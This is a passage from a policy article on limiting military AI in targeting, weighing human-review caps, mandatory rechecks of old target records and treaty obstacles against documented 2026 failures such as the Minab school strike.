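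But the proposals mostly concern technical failures. Just Security notes that few require anyone to report civilian harm or cases in which people relied too much on the software. The Minab strike might never enter such a repository, because Maven may have worked as its makers intended.

### Limits on tasks, pace and old targets

A ban on AI removes the risk of AI error from the uses it covers. Besides Missy Cummings's proposed ban on generative AI in weapons and the call to insulate armies from commercial models, the main proposed bans are the Senate draft's prohibitions on AI in nuclear launch decisions and on autonomous killing without appropriate human judgment. These cover the most alarming uses, but not decision support in the earlier stages of the targeting cycle, where most of the known failures began.

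No bill limits the pace of targeting, although the objection's premise about volume does not depend on the software's accuracy. Airwars counted 17,000 targets of American and Israeli attacks in 40 days of the Iran war, or about 425 a day. In a June 2026 court filing, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to work in Maven that sent munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

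A cap on targets could depend on how many people are available to review them. Suppose a rule required half an hour of human review for each planned target. Twenty analysts on a 12-hour shift could then approve at most 480 targets, and a commander who wanted more would need more analysts. The rule would have to specify what the analysts check and for how long, because even the 20-second checks in Gaza reportedly satisfied the rules there. It would also need an exception for a ship or base under attack, which commanders would be tempted to stretch.

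A narrower rule would require commanders to recheck any fixed target whose record is older than, say, 90 days against a recent image before striking it. Because the check would be compulsory, it would not depend on a hurried commander's choice, unlike target vetting, or on a supplier's software, unlike Palantir's additions to Maven. The table applies these safeguards to the two best-documented failures of 2026.

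| Safeguard | Chinese ship report | Minab school strike |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the action | In place, but officials found the error with aircraft already flying | Apparently in place, but nobody stopped the strike |
| Testers evaluate the software first | Could have shown how often it misidentifies cargo | Little help, because the record was wrong |
| Analysts label AI-assisted reports | Might have prompted questions sooner | Little help, because the record was older than Maven |
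| Commanders limit the number of targets | No effect on a single report | More time to check, if staff used it |
| Staff recheck old target records | No effect on a new report | Would probably have revealed the school |

No single safeguard would clearly have prevented both. The recheck is the most promising for Minab, and it does not depend on the quality of the AI.

### Why governments resist binding rules

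The US military "tends to balk" at limits on the pace or scale of its operations, according to Just Security. Its leaders believe that speed wins wars and that rivals will not hold back. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the US Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he fears that controls could constrain the technology unnecessarily and that Congress will be slow to loosen them as the software improves. That concern is serious because AI has improved so quickly since 2025. It is a stronger argument against bans on named technologies than against a standard like Slotkin's, which a better system could meet without a change in the law.

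Treaties are also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could change its targeting software after they leave. Nuclear states also have a reason not to disclose how their warning systems use AI, since doing so might show an enemy how to deceive those systems.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have run into these obstacles. In September 2026 delegates had a draft text that combined prohibitions with regulations, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called that structure a valuable framework. The November conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most decision-support systems.

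The verification problem does not apply to rules a country makes for its own forces. Congress could require American officers to label AI-assisted reports and recheck old targets whatever China or Russia does. Rechecking would slow targeting somewhat, but a fixed site, such as a school that has stood beside a naval base for ten years, will still be there the next day.
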